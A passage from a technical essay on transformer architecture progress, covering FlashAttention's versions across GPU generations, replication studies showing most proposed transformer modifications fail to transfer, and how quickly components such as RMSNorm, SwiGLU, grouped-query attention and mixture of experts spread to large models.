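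$$\text{standard:}\ \ \Theta(Nd + N^2) \qquad\quad \text{FlashAttention:}\ \ \Theta\!\left(\frac{N^2 d^2}{M}\right)$$

On-chip memory can hold a block of about $M/d$ queries, so there are about $Nd/M$ blocks. For each block, the chip reads all the keys and values, on the order of $Nd$ numbers. Multiplying these two counts gives the formula. Dao and colleagues also prove that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every memory size between $d$ and $Nd$.

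The traffic still grows with the square of the text's length, but the constant factor is much smaller. With 100 KB of on-chip memory, or about 50,000 16-bit numbers, the ratio $d^2/M$ is about 1/12 for heads of size 64 and 1/3 for heads of size 128. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors, but the first is close to the ninefold reduction that Dao and colleagues measured on GPT-2. The saving shrinks with larger heads and grows with larger on-chip memory.

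Unlike the traffic, the extra memory grows only in proportion to the sequence length, because the kernel stores one or two numbers per query instead of a full table of attention scores. In tests, FlashAttention used up to 20 times less memory than standard attention and could handle 65,536 tokens on a 40 GB A100.

These savings apply to training and to reading a prompt. When a model generates text, each head has only one new query at a time, so its table of scores has a single row. In a multi-head model, each head of size 128 reads 256 numbers of keys and values for every earlier token, and keeping the scores on the chip saves moving only about 4 other numbers per token.

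### Versions 1 and 2 on the A100

The speedup from the first version depended heavily on the comparison. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on eight A100s with FlashAttention and with two existing programs, Hugging Face's widely used library and NVIDIA's more optimized Megatron-LM:

| Model | Hugging Face | Megatron-LM | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 days | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
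| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 days | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |

FlashAttention trained models 3 to 3.5 times as fast as the common library but only 1.7 times as fast as well-optimized code, and the models reached the same perplexity to within 0.1. It trained BERT on texts of only 512 tokens in 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 minutes for NVIDIA's record-setting program.

A developer could also use the saved time to train on longer texts. GPT-2 small took 3.6 days to train with a context of 4,096 tokens, less than Megatron-LM needed for 1,024, and its perplexity fell from 18.2 to 17.5. FlashAttention improved the model's predictions indirectly, by making it practical to train with a longer context.

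The first version still used only 25 to 40 percent of the A100's peak arithmetic speed, while well-optimized matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90 percent. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, raised this to between 50 and 73 percent with three changes:

- The new version divides by $\ell$ only once, at the end. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second in matrix multiplication but only 19.5 trillion in other arithmetic, so each division or rescaling is expensive.
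- It spreads the queries of one head over several multiprocessors. The first version gave each head of each text to one multiprocessor, which left some idle when a batch contained only a few long texts. Phil Tillet had first tried this in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels.
- Inside a multiprocessor, it divides the queries among groups of threads instead of the keys, so the groups do not have to exchange partial results.

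Attention itself became about twice as fast. The effect on a whole training run depended on the length of the texts, as these speeds in trillions of operations per second per GPU show:

| Model and context | Without FlashAttention | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2k tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 8k tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 2k tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 |
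| 2.7 billion parameters, 8k tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 |

At 2,000 tokens, version 2 was only 4 to 8 percent faster than version 1, because attention was a small part of the computation. At 8,000 tokens, it was almost 30 percent faster than version 1 and about three times as fast as standard attention. The throughput figures count all attention scores, although causal masking makes half of them unnecessary. Leaving those out would lower the 8,000-token figures by nearly a fifth, so the highest one, 72 percent of the A100's peak, is somewhat overstated.

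### A new version for each chip

When Dao ran version 2 unchanged on the H100, it reached up to 335 trillion operations per second, faster than on the A100 but only about a third of what the new chip could do. Dao predicted that code written for the H100 would run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as that, and a year later Shah and colleagues measured almost exactly that speedup for version 3.

Part of the problem was that version 2 did not use the H100's new instructions. It also mostly loaded data, multiplied matrices and did other arithmetic one after another, although the chip can do all three at the same time. The overlap matters because the exponentials in the softmax are slow. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in matrix multiplication but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. A head of size 128 needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take half as long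 as the matrix multiplications. In version 3, two groups of threads take turns, so that one computes its softmax while the other multiplies matrices. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 trillion operations per second. With further overlapping, version 3 reached up to 740 trillion, or 75 percent of the peak.

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, changed this balance again. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlashAttention-4* that each multiprocessor on the B200 multiplies matrices twice as fast as on the H100 but computes exponentials no faster per clock cycle. For one block of 128 queries and 128 keys, the matrix multiplications took at least 2,048 cycles on the H100 and take 1,024 on the B200. The exponentials take 1,024 cycles on both, so they no longer fit easily into the time the matrix multiplications need.

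Version 4 therefore computes 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials in another part of the chip. It writes $2^x$ as a whole power of two times $2^f$, with $f$ between 0 and 1. Computing the whole power only requires setting a few bits, and a cubic polynomial approximates $2^f$. The polynomial's error is at most 0.009 percent, which makes practically no difference because rounding to 16 bits already causes errors of up to 0.4 percent.

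Version 4 also skips most of the rescaling. The running maximum only has to prevent overflow, so version 4 keeps the old maximum until a new score would require a correction by more than a factor of 256. In the example with four scores, it would keep 2 as the maximum. The totals after the second block would then be 4.221 and 110.64, and their ratio is still 26.2.

In the backward pass, on-chip memory is the bottleneck. Reading and writing it would take 3,328 cycles per block, compared with 2,560 for the matrix multiplications. Version 4 cuts the memory time to 2,688 cycles by having pairs of thread blocks share the data they load.

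Version 4 reaches up to 1,613 trillion operations per second on the B200. In the forward pass, it ran 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel and 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library. NVIDIA has added many of the same techniques to newer versions of cuDNN, which perform about as well. Version 3 does not run on the B200, because Blackwell does not support the H100's matrix instructions. Version 2 does run on it, but NVIDIA reports that version 4 is 3.6 times as fast in the forward pass at 32,768 tokens, so version 2 reaches no more than 20 percent of the chip's peak speed.

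| Chip | Peak, trillion operations per second | Older version, share of peak | New version, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | Version 1: 25–40% | Version 2: up to 73% |
| H100 | 989 | Version 2: about 35% | Version 3: up to 75% |
| B200 | 2,250 | Version 2: at most 20% | Version 4: up to 71% |

FlashAttention's best speed rose sevenfold from version 2 to version 4, from 230 to 1,613 trillion operations per second. The peak speed of the chips rose by about the same factor, and utilization stayed near 70 percent. Without the later work on FlashAttention, utilization would have fallen from 73 percent to 20 or less, so most of that work prevented a loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, compares such optimization to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Anyone who counts the sevenfold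 gain as algorithmic progress and also counts the faster chips is counting most of the gain twice.

The post also argues that such gains are limited because utilization cannot exceed 100 percent. When utilization is already 71 to 75 percent, a perfect kernel could speed up attention by at most another factor of 1.4 on the same chip with the same number format. Progress on the B200 since version 4 fits this limit. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3 percent over version 4, although one of the four cases, the causal forward pass, was 1.5 percent slower. Lower-precision numbers allow further speedups. Version 3 reached almost 1,200 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, though with larger rounding errors.

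FlashAttention will probably keep needing new versions for some time. Zadouri and colleagues note that NVIDIA's B300 doubles the speed of exponentials, which should make part of version 4's design less useful. *MpFA* (2026) notes that even within the Blackwell generation, data-center and consumer chips handle data so differently that each needs its own attention kernel design. Writing these kernels requires rare expertise, although that may be changing. Version 4 is written in a Python-based language and compiles in seconds, and *AVO* (2026) proposes having AI agents search for faster kernels.

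### Exact and approximate attention

Before FlashAttention, many researchers tried to avoid the quadratic cost by approximating attention. Dao and colleagues observe that many of these methods reduced the number of operations without saving time, because they ignored memory traffic. FlashAttention then removed much of the remaining advantage. On Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, they compared speed and average accuracy:

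| Method | Speed relative to standard attention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 1.0 | 59.3% |
| FlashAttention | 2.4 | 59.8% |
| Linformer | 2.5 | 54.9% |
| Linear attention | 2.3 | 59.6% |
| Performer | 1.8 | 58.9% |
| Local attention | 1.7 | 56.0% |
| Reformer | 1.3 | 57.6% |

FlashAttention computes the same function as standard attention, so the half-point difference between them is noise, and linear attention is about as accurate as both. But no approximate method was clearly faster than FlashAttention without being less accurate, so developers had little reason to risk an approximation. In 2023, Dao wrote that most large training runs still used standard attention, as far as was known. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, also finds that exact attention is now competitive in speed with approximate methods.

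FlashAttention is faster than many approximations only up to a certain text length. Its arithmetic still grows with the square of the length, while theirs grows in proportion to it. In the first version's tests, some approximations became faster between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Version 2 was about twice as fast, which should have moved that point to about twice the length. At a million tokens, Rabe and Staats's memory-saving method still took 45 seconds to compute a single attention head on one TPU.

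Sparse and linear attention have returned for long contexts, in models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K3. Sparse methods can use the same block-by-block approach. Dao and colleagues built a version of FlashAttention that skips chosen blocks, and it ran two to four times as fast as the exact version.

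## Why most proposed changes were not adopted

Researchers have proposed many more changes to the transformer than developers have adopted. The proposals usually included an experiment in which the change beat a baseline. Two studies, published five years apart, reimplemented dozens of these changes and trained a model with each one under the same conditions, and most of the gains disappeared.

### The 2021 test

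In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested 51 variants of a T5-style encoder-decoder with 223 million parameters. Some were versions of the same idea. With a few exceptions, each variant roughly matched the baseline in either parameters or operations. The baseline already used pre-norm because every implementation at the time did.

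They trained each design five times for 65,536 steps to measure the variation between runs, and also for the full 524,288 steps. The baseline ended with a loss of 1.838, and its short runs had a standard deviation of 0.005. Of the 51 variants, 35 ended with a higher loss than the baseline. Only ten improved on it by more than 0.015, or three standard deviations:

| Variants | Reduction in loss | Extra cost |
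|---|---|---|
| Five gated feed-forward layers | 0.024 to 0.049 | none |
| RMSNorm | 0.017 | none (5 percent faster) |
| Two mixture-of-experts designs | 0.053 and 0.080 | about 3 and 5 times the parameters |
| Product key memory, which looks up entries in a large learned table | 0.040 | almost twice the parameters |
| Mixture of softmaxes, which averages several output distributions | 0.017 | 47 percent more operations |

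Gated layers, RMSNorm and mixtures of experts, which did well in the test, all later became common in large models, while most of the other variants did not.

Narang and colleagues noticed that the successful changes were small, made the model bigger or slower, or came from the software library they were using. Shazeer, who had proposed the gated layers, and William Fedus, who had helped develop one of the two mixture-of-experts designs, were both co-authors. The test may have favored their methods partly because their inventors knew how to make them work in this library. To check for mistakes in the other methods, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the implementation was correct.

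The results also depended on the rest of the model. When the team switched the baseline from relative to learned absolute positions, the advantage of the smaller mixture-of-experts design fell from 0.053 to 0.019. Narang and colleagues concluded that changes to the transformer often do not carry over from one implementation or application to another.

### Noise and multiple tests

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with mostly newer changes and a Llama-style model of 1.2 billion parameters. (They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline.) They trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens with the same learning rate and optimizer settings. The main measure was average accuracy on twelve benchmarks.

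Training starts from random weights, so the same design can score differently each time it is trained. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline with three random seeds and measured averages of 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent. The mean is 48.29 and the standard deviation is 0.21. A new design's score of 48.5 in one run is not evidence of improvement, because the baseline can score that high too.

A common rule is to accept a difference of more than two standard deviations, which chance alone produces about 5 percent of the time. With 19 changes, that is too lenient. If all 19 were useless, the probability that at least one would pass is

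$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests, so each change has to show a difference so large that chance would produce it only 0.26 percent of the time. Here that means about three standard deviations, or 0.63 points.

Six changes improved the average by more than two standard deviations, six lowered it by more than two, and seven fell in between. After the correction, only two improvements remained, Softpick and HybridNorm, along with five of the declines. The table shows the difference from the baseline in percentage points for some of the 19 changes:

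| Change | What it does | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | allows attention weights of exactly zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | uses post-norm in the feed-forward part | +0.67 | diverged |
| Query-key normalization | limits attention scores | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich norm | also normalizes sublayer outputs | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| Query-key normalization with GEGLU | combines two changes | +0.34 | +1.69 |
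| GEGLU | replaces SiLU with GELU in the gate | +0.05 | not tested |
| LayerScale | starts with each sublayer's output multiplied by 0.0001 | −0.91 | not tested |
| Hyper-connections | adds parallel residual streams | −2.03 | diverged |
| Attention residuals | feeds each layer a weighted average of earlier outputs | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | makes attention sharper in longer texts | −6.21 | diverged |
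| Sigmoid attention | weights each token separately, without a softmax | −16.12 | −18.03 |

Even the two surviving improvements are uncertain. The correction treats the standard deviation of 0.21 as exact, although it comes from only three runs. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times and compared the two groups of runs with a test that allows for this uncertainty. The test gave a probability of 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 when multiplied by 19, above the usual threshold of 0.05. HybridNorm had only one run at this size, and a similar test gives a probability of about 0.11 even before the correction. The drops of 6 and 16 points are far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

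HybridNorm then failed at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Seven promising changes finished training at this size, and all seven beat the baseline. But the 3-billion baseline was a single run, so if it scored low by chance, all seven would look better than they were. Among the completed models, Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the combination of query-key normalization and GEGLU came first.

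Zhao and colleagues call this combination the production stack of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, but Llama 3 uses SwiGLU and Gemma 2 has no query-key normalization. These models therefore don't show that the test agrees with what leading developers do. The paper also says that PaLM adopted squared ReLU, but PaLM uses SwiGLU. It credits DeepSeek-V3 with hyper-connections, but DeepSeek introduced parallel residual streams in V4.

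The separate results for the two components are easier to interpret. GEGLU and SwiGLU were practically tied, as they were in Shazeer's experiments and in the 2021 test. Query-key normalization did not meet the corrected threshold, even though OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 all use it. The baseline here trained smoothly, so there was no instability for the normalization to correct.

### Low loss and poor scores

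Sigmoid attention ended with a validation loss of 2.547, 2.4 percent above the baseline's 2.489, but its average benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower, at 32.2 percent, which is little better than guessing. SSMax's loss was 3.0 percent higher than the baseline's and its accuracy 6 points lower. A developer who looked only at the loss would have considered both changes slightly harmful.

Zhao and colleagues say sigmoid attention failed because it can't concentrate on one token. They report that accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 42 percent to almost zero, and that each of the other tasks lost 3 to 8 points. These losses can't account for the full decline, because even if every other task had lost 8 points, the average loss would be only 11 points.

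The length of the test questions may explain more of it. Their version divides every attention weight by the length of the text, and both training and validation used only 1,024-token passages. Many benchmark questions are much shorter. If the software divides by the actual length, a 100-token question produces weights about ten times as large as the model learned to use, and the validation loss would not reveal this.

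Loss is also too noisy to identify small improvements. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on a different brand of chip, its loss changed by 0.015, more than the reductions from query-key normalization (0.012) and Softpick (0.008). Average accuracy differed by 0.01 points between the two baseline runs, but scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to 2.9 points, so a gain of two points on one benchmark is weak evidence of an improvement.

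The 2021 test had already shown gaps of this kind. The variants' ranking by loss agreed fairly well with their ranking on SuperGLUE (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well with their ranking on factual questions (0.69). Transparent attention, which adds weighted connections between encoder layers, had a loss 2 percent higher than the baseline's, but its SuperGLUE score was 54.3, against 71.7 for the baseline. Its translation score was slightly higher than the baseline's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap mainly affects changes to the output of attention, but transparent attention changes the connections between layers.

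Developers of larger models have run into the same problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, calls held-out loss a poor predictor of how designs rank on benchmarks.

### Different formulas under the same name

Several of the changes in the 2026 test differ from the published methods whose names they carry:

| Change | Published version | Version tested in 2026 |
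|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid attention | $\sigma(z - \ln n)$ | $\sigma(z + b)/n$, with $b$ starting at 0 |
| Softpick | $\max(0,\,e^{z}-1)\,/\,\sum\lvert e^{z}-1\rvert$ | $\max(0,\ \mathrm{softmax}(z) - 1/n)$ |
| Attention residuals | query starts at zero | query starts at random, scores divided by $\sqrt d$ |
| Hyper-connections | streams mix before and after each sublayer | two streams, mixed only afterward |

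Here $z$ is an attention score, $n$ the number of tokens, $d$ the width of the stream and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function.

The difference is large for sigmoid attention. Suppose one token out of 1,024 has a score of 10 and the rest have a score of 0. Softmax gives that token 96 percent of the total weight, the published sigmoid formula gives it 49 percent, and the tested formula gives it 0.2 percent at the start of training. The model can correct this by learning a very negative $b$, but $b$ starts far from a useful value.

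Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues had warned in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) that dividing by a power of $n$ works poorly without a suitable starting value for $b$. With their own formula, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2,048-token texts averaged 49.5 percent on nine benchmarks, against 49.4 for softmax. At 4,096 tokens it scored a point lower than softmax, and an extra normalization of the attention output fixed this. At 7 billion parameters, sigmoid attention with that normalization scored 59.6 percent, against 59.0 for softmax, and each training step was 1.13 times as fast. The 16-point drop is therefore evidence against one version of sigmoid attention, but little evidence about the published one.

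Softpick is the opposite case, because the published version did worse. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) proposed a replacement for softmax that would let attention heads ignore every token. When no token is relevant, an ordinary head tends to put its weight on the first one. The new formula matched softmax at 340 million parameters, but at 1.8 billion its training loss was 0.12 higher and its accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.5 to 6 points lower. The best-scoring change in the 2026 test is a different function from the one in *Softpick*, which had already done worse than softmax at a similar size.

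Attention residuals are the most consequential case. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives the sum of all earlier outputs. With attention residuals, it receives a weighted average of them, with weights set by a learned query vector in each layer. Zhao and colleagues measured a loss 13 percent above the baseline's and ruled out a coding error after comparing their version with the original line by line. But *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the original formula without their division by $\sqrt d$. At a width of 2,048, this divides every score by about 45, so the query has to grow much longer before a layer can give one earlier output more weight than another. With a fixed learning rate and a short run, that could be a serious handicap, though nobody has tested whether it explains the failure.

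Attention residuals work in much larger models. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* uses them, and the slight gain Raschka reports requires only about 2 percent more computation during use. Yandex also adopted them in its 80-billion-parameter model. A developer who relied on the 2026 test would have rejected a change that two companies went on to use.

### Recipes favor the existing design

A training recipe includes the learning rate, warm-up, initialization and optimizer settings. Developers have refined the usual Llama-style recipe over many runs of the usual Llama-style model, whereas neither study tuned the recipe for each change. Let $L^*$ be the loss a design reaches with its own best recipe, and let $p(r)$ be the extra loss from using recipe $r$ instead. Comparing two designs with the same recipe then measures

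$$L_{\text{new}}(r) - L_{\text{old}}(r) = \big(L^*_{\text{new}} - L^*_{\text{old}}\big) + p_{\text{new}}(r) - p_{\text{old}}(r)$$

If $r$ was developed for the old design, $p_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero but $p_{\text{new}}$ can be large, which makes the new design look worse than it is. A gain under these conditions is good evidence for the new design, but a failure is much weaker evidence against it.

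Narang and colleagues replied that a really useful change should work without special tuning, and that a few of the variants should have suited the shared recipe by chance. They also tried to rescue one failure, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. After 65,536 steps it had a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. They tried 25 configurations, but only two helped, and the better one reached 2.265, closing about 60 percent of the gap. They also departed from the shared recipe for two initialization methods, switching optimizers because both did badly with the standard one.

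The adopted components support the objection. Much of the value of pre-norm and query-key normalization comes from the higher learning rates they allow, and a test with a fixed training recipe would not have shown that benefit.

LayerScale may be a current example. Zhao and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. They suggest that sublayers that start almost switched off may not catch up within 23 billion tokens of training. Ramapuram and colleagues used the same starting value in language models of up to 440 million parameters. They tried seven learning rates and found a slight benefit for softmax attention.

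Zhao and colleagues kept the recipe fixed because separate tuning can bias the result in the other direction. A researcher who tries 25 settings for a new method and one for the baseline will probably measure a gain even if the new method is no better. This may be why so many published gains disappear when someone else repeats the experiment. A fair comparison gives both designs the same number of attempts, which multiplies the number of training runs.

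### Before a large training run

A laboratory has good reason to be cautious even about changes that probably work, because a small gain is worth taking only if the risk of failure is very low. Suppose a change saves 2 percent of the cost of a run but has a 5 percent chance of ruining it halfway through. The expected loss is 5 percent of half the cost, or 2.5 percent of the full cost, which is more than the saving.

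Before adopting a change, a developer needs to know that its gain over an equally tuned baseline is larger than the variation between random seeds. The gain should also hold at several model sizes, because HybridNorm shows that a change can look good at one size and make training diverge at the next. The tests have to cover the tasks the model is meant for, since common benchmarks can miss a weakness like the one MiniMax found in its mixed attention. The change also has to run fast on the chips the developer will use and work with the other changes planned for the same training run.

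*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that Yandex added changes one after another and trained each configuration from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, almost 90 times as many as in the 2026 test. The main pretraining stage used 17.5 trillion. Even after these tests, activations in the mixture-of-experts layers grew unstably at the learning rate predicted by the scaling experiments, and Yandex had to add a penalty to the loss to control them. The whole project, including work on data, took about six months.

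Accuracy tests like the one in 2026 also miss some of the most useful kinds of change. Grouped-query attention was part of that test's baseline, but if it had been a candidate, its smaller cache would not have raised its score. FlashAttention would have shown no change in accuracy apart from rounding differences. The test would also have missed gains that appear only in larger models or longer texts.

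Small gains are the hardest to detect. A researcher would need about 16 runs of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.21 points, which equals the noise floor, even without correcting for multiple tests. Zhao and colleagues had the budget for only one run of most designs and could not add eight more to check four borderline improvements. Ten changes worth 0.2 points each would add 2 points in total if their effects were independent, but this test would probably reject all ten.

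## How fast each component spread

After a component does well in small tests, time passes before a developer risks a large training run on it. The table below gives three dates for each component: its first publication, its first use in a model near the largest of its day, and the year when most new open-weight models used it. The lag is the number of months between the first two dates.

A model counts as near the largest if it has at least a tenth as many parameters as the biggest one known at the time, excluding mixtures of experts. Llama 2 qualifies, with 70 billion parameters to PaLM's 540 billion, but EleutherAI's GPT-J doesn't, because it had 6 billion when GPT-3 had 175 billion. The last column is an estimate based on well-known model families, since nobody keeps a complete list of open-weight models.

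| Component | First published | First use near the largest size | Lag (months) | Most new open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | September 2018 | GPT-2, February 2019 | 5 | by 2021 |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 | 2023 |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 | 2023 |
| Rotary embeddings | March 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 13 | 2023 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 | unknown |
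| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 | 2024 |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 | not yet |
| *For comparison:* | | | | |
| Multi-query attention | November 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 29 | never |
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | GShard, June 2020 | 41 | 2025 |

Some of these dates are open to dispute. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) describe DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher as GPT-2's design with two changes, RMSNorm and a relative position encoding that few later models used. Their training data dates from November 2020, so they may have chosen RMSNorm about a year before they published. T5 came out in the same month as the RMSNorm paper and normalized in the same way, so the lag is zero if T5 counts as the first use.

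PaLM used multi-query attention, though some published comparisons wrongly list it with ordinary multi-head attention. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog, lists it with multi-query attention, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings. Pope and colleagues, who include PaLM's lead author Aakanksha Chowdhery, designed their approach to serving the model around its multi-query attention.

### Waiting for the next large run

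PaLM adopted SwiGLU, rotary embeddings and multi-query attention together, so their adoption lags of 26, 13 and 29 months differ only because the papers introducing them came out at different times. Google may have liked all three equally. Very large training runs were rare at the time. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Gopher in December 2021, Rae and colleagues list only two dense models larger than GPT-3: Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion.

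From RMSNorm onward, the lags shorten steadily, from 26 months to zero. Part of this decline is probably real, because many more developers now train large models, and they do so more often. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes 93 models from January to November 2026. Most are open-weight, and 28 of the 93 have at least 500 billion parameters.

But the seven components are in the table because they had succeeded by 2025, and that selection also produces such a trend. A component published in mid-2024 that took as long as SwiGLU would reach its first very large model in the second half of 2026, too late for the table. Only fast successes can appear among the recent entries, so the table is weak evidence that adoption has sped up.

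### Cheap trials

Components spread faster when a developer can try them without a full training run. FlashAttention needs no retraining. Ainslie and colleagues showed how to convert a finished model to grouped-query attention with 5 percent extra training. Rotary embeddings require a new model, but a small one is enough for a first test, and the change takes little code. EleutherAI tested them within weeks of Su's blog post and used them in GPT-J in June 2021, ten months before PaLM.

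DeepSeek's two attention methods allow a closer comparison because both came from the same company. Latent attention changes what the model learns to store, so a developer normally has to choose it before training starts. The first large model from another laboratory to use it was Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July 2025, 14 months after DeepSeek-V2. Developers can add DeepSeek's other method, sparse attention, to a model that is already trained. DeepSeek released it in September 2025, and the Chinese company Zhipu used it in GLM-5 five months later, in February 2026. Moonshot added it to Kimi K3 about three months after releasing that model. Sparse attention may not have spread faster only because it was easier to try. By then these companies already used latent attention, and DeepSeek had become much better known.

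Having a method's inventor in the same company does not guarantee fast adoption. Shazeer devised both SwiGLU and multi-query attention at Google and co-wrote the PaLM paper, yet both methods took more than two years to appear in PaLM. DeepSeek had no lag because it published latent attention together with a large model that used it. People also carry methods between companies. Sharan Narang led the 2021 test in which gated layers and RMSNorm did well, then worked on PaLM and later co-wrote Meta's Llama 2 paper.

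### Demand for cheap generation

Multi-query and grouped-query attention solve the same problem, but multi-query attention took 29 months to reach a very large model, while grouped-query attention took two. Grouped-query attention keeps more of the model's quality, but the larger difference is probably that few companies generated text for large numbers of users in 2019, and many did by mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

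Meta's own models show how this demand built up. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) argue that the best model for a given level of quality is the fastest to run, even if another is cheaper to train. They therefore trained small models for longer than usual, but kept multi-head attention at all four sizes. The largest LLaMA, with 80 layers and 64 heads of size 128, needs 5 GiB of KV cache for 2,048 tokens.

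Five months later, Touvron and colleagues doubled the context length for Llama 2, which would also have doubled this cache, and gave the larger models grouped-query attention. The main sizes of Llama 3 also used it in 2024. A few developers waited longer. Raschka notes that OLMo 2 still used multi-head attention when it was released, and that a 32-billion-parameter version with grouped-query attention followed three months later.

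The developers of Falcon, a series of open models from Abu Dhabi, developed grouped keys and values at about the same time as Ainslie and colleagues. When several teams face the same bottleneck, a solution can spread quickly partly because more than one of them has already thought of it.

### The LLaMA recipe

RMSNorm, rotary embeddings and SwiGLU all became standard in open-weight models in 2023, two to four years after they first appeared. The most likely cause is Meta's release of LLaMA in February of that year.

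Touvron and colleagues credit an earlier model for each of their main changes to the 2017 transformer: GPT-3 for pre-norm, PaLM for SwiGLU and "GPTNeo" for rotary embeddings. By "GPTNeo" they probably mean EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, since the older GPT-Neo used learned position embeddings. They use RMSNorm for normalization, and their attention code uses FlashAttention's backward pass. None of these components was new, and the paper reports no ablations of them. Touvron and colleagues relied on the earlier success of large models trained with these components.

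Other developers then did the same with LLaMA. Its smallest versions ran on a single GPU, and anyone with the weights could check that the design worked. *TinyLlama* (2024) describes a small open model that uses pre-norm, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, "following Llama". *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that Llama's design strongly influenced Alibaba's Qwen and the French company Mistral's models. Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral 7B and Yi, all from the second half of 2023, combine RMSNorm, rotary embeddings and SwiGLU. Falcon was an exception, with LayerNorm and no gate. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) finds RMSNorm in most open-weight language models since then, whereas many image models still use normalization that subtracts the mean.

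Copying a whole recipe makes sense for a team that can afford only one large run. Others have already trained the same network, so if the loss spikes, the team can look for the cause in its data or code. The team can also start from known learning rates, and its users can run the model with software written for Llama.

The recipe has since become the standard test bed for research. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (November 2026), a study of optimizers, uses Llama-style models of three sizes with pre-norm, RMSNorm, rotary embeddings with the original base of 10,000, and SwiGLU. The two larger ones also have grouped-query attention. Researchers who use the recipe can compare their results with earlier ones, but they also tune their new methods to the design already in use.

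### Optimized code as lock-in

Fast code for a popular component gives it an advantage over newer ones that has nothing to do with the mathematics. The time for a calculation is roughly

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed of the chip} \times \text{utilization}}$$

Suppose a new kind of attention needs half as many operations as the standard kind. If its code reaches 30 percent of the chip's peak speed and FlashAttention reaches 70 percent, the new method takes 17 percent longer than FlashAttention. Its inventors would have to write much better code before anyone could benefit, and few people will do that for a component that nobody uses yet.

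Available code also affects design details. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) explains that FlashAttention-2's open code let the developers use attention heads of size 128, which ran faster on long texts than heads of size 64. Raschka suspects that Mistral gave up sliding windows partly because plain grouped-query attention could use better-optimized code, though Mistral has not confirmed this.

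A technique's popularity can itself be a reason to adopt it. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* reports tests of fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a gap in a text. The developers broadly confirmed that it did little harm to ordinary performance, but left it out because few others had adopted it at the time. Although this is a training method rather than a component of the network, a team choosing components has the same incentive to wait for others.

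Lock-in can be overcome. MiniMax gave missing software as one reason for abandoning linear attention in 2025, and less than a year later Moonshot had written the missing parts for its own version. The programming was worth paying for because Moonshot was about to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the savings at that size were large enough to cover it.

### Mixture of experts, the slowest of all

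Shazeer and colleagues published the modern mixture of experts in January 2017, five months before the transformer, and placed it between the layers of an LSTM. GShard, a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters, brought the design to very large transformers in June 2020. Most open-weight developers did not adopt it until 2025.

Mixture-of-experts models spread slowly partly because they were hard to train. A small network called the router decides which experts process each token. If one expert happens to improve early, the router sends it more tokens, so it improves further while others go unused. Developers countered this by adding a term to the loss that pushed the model to use its experts more evenly but made its predictions somewhat worse. DeepSeek-V3 instead relies mainly on adjusting the scores the router uses to select experts, without changing the weights given to the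 chosen experts.

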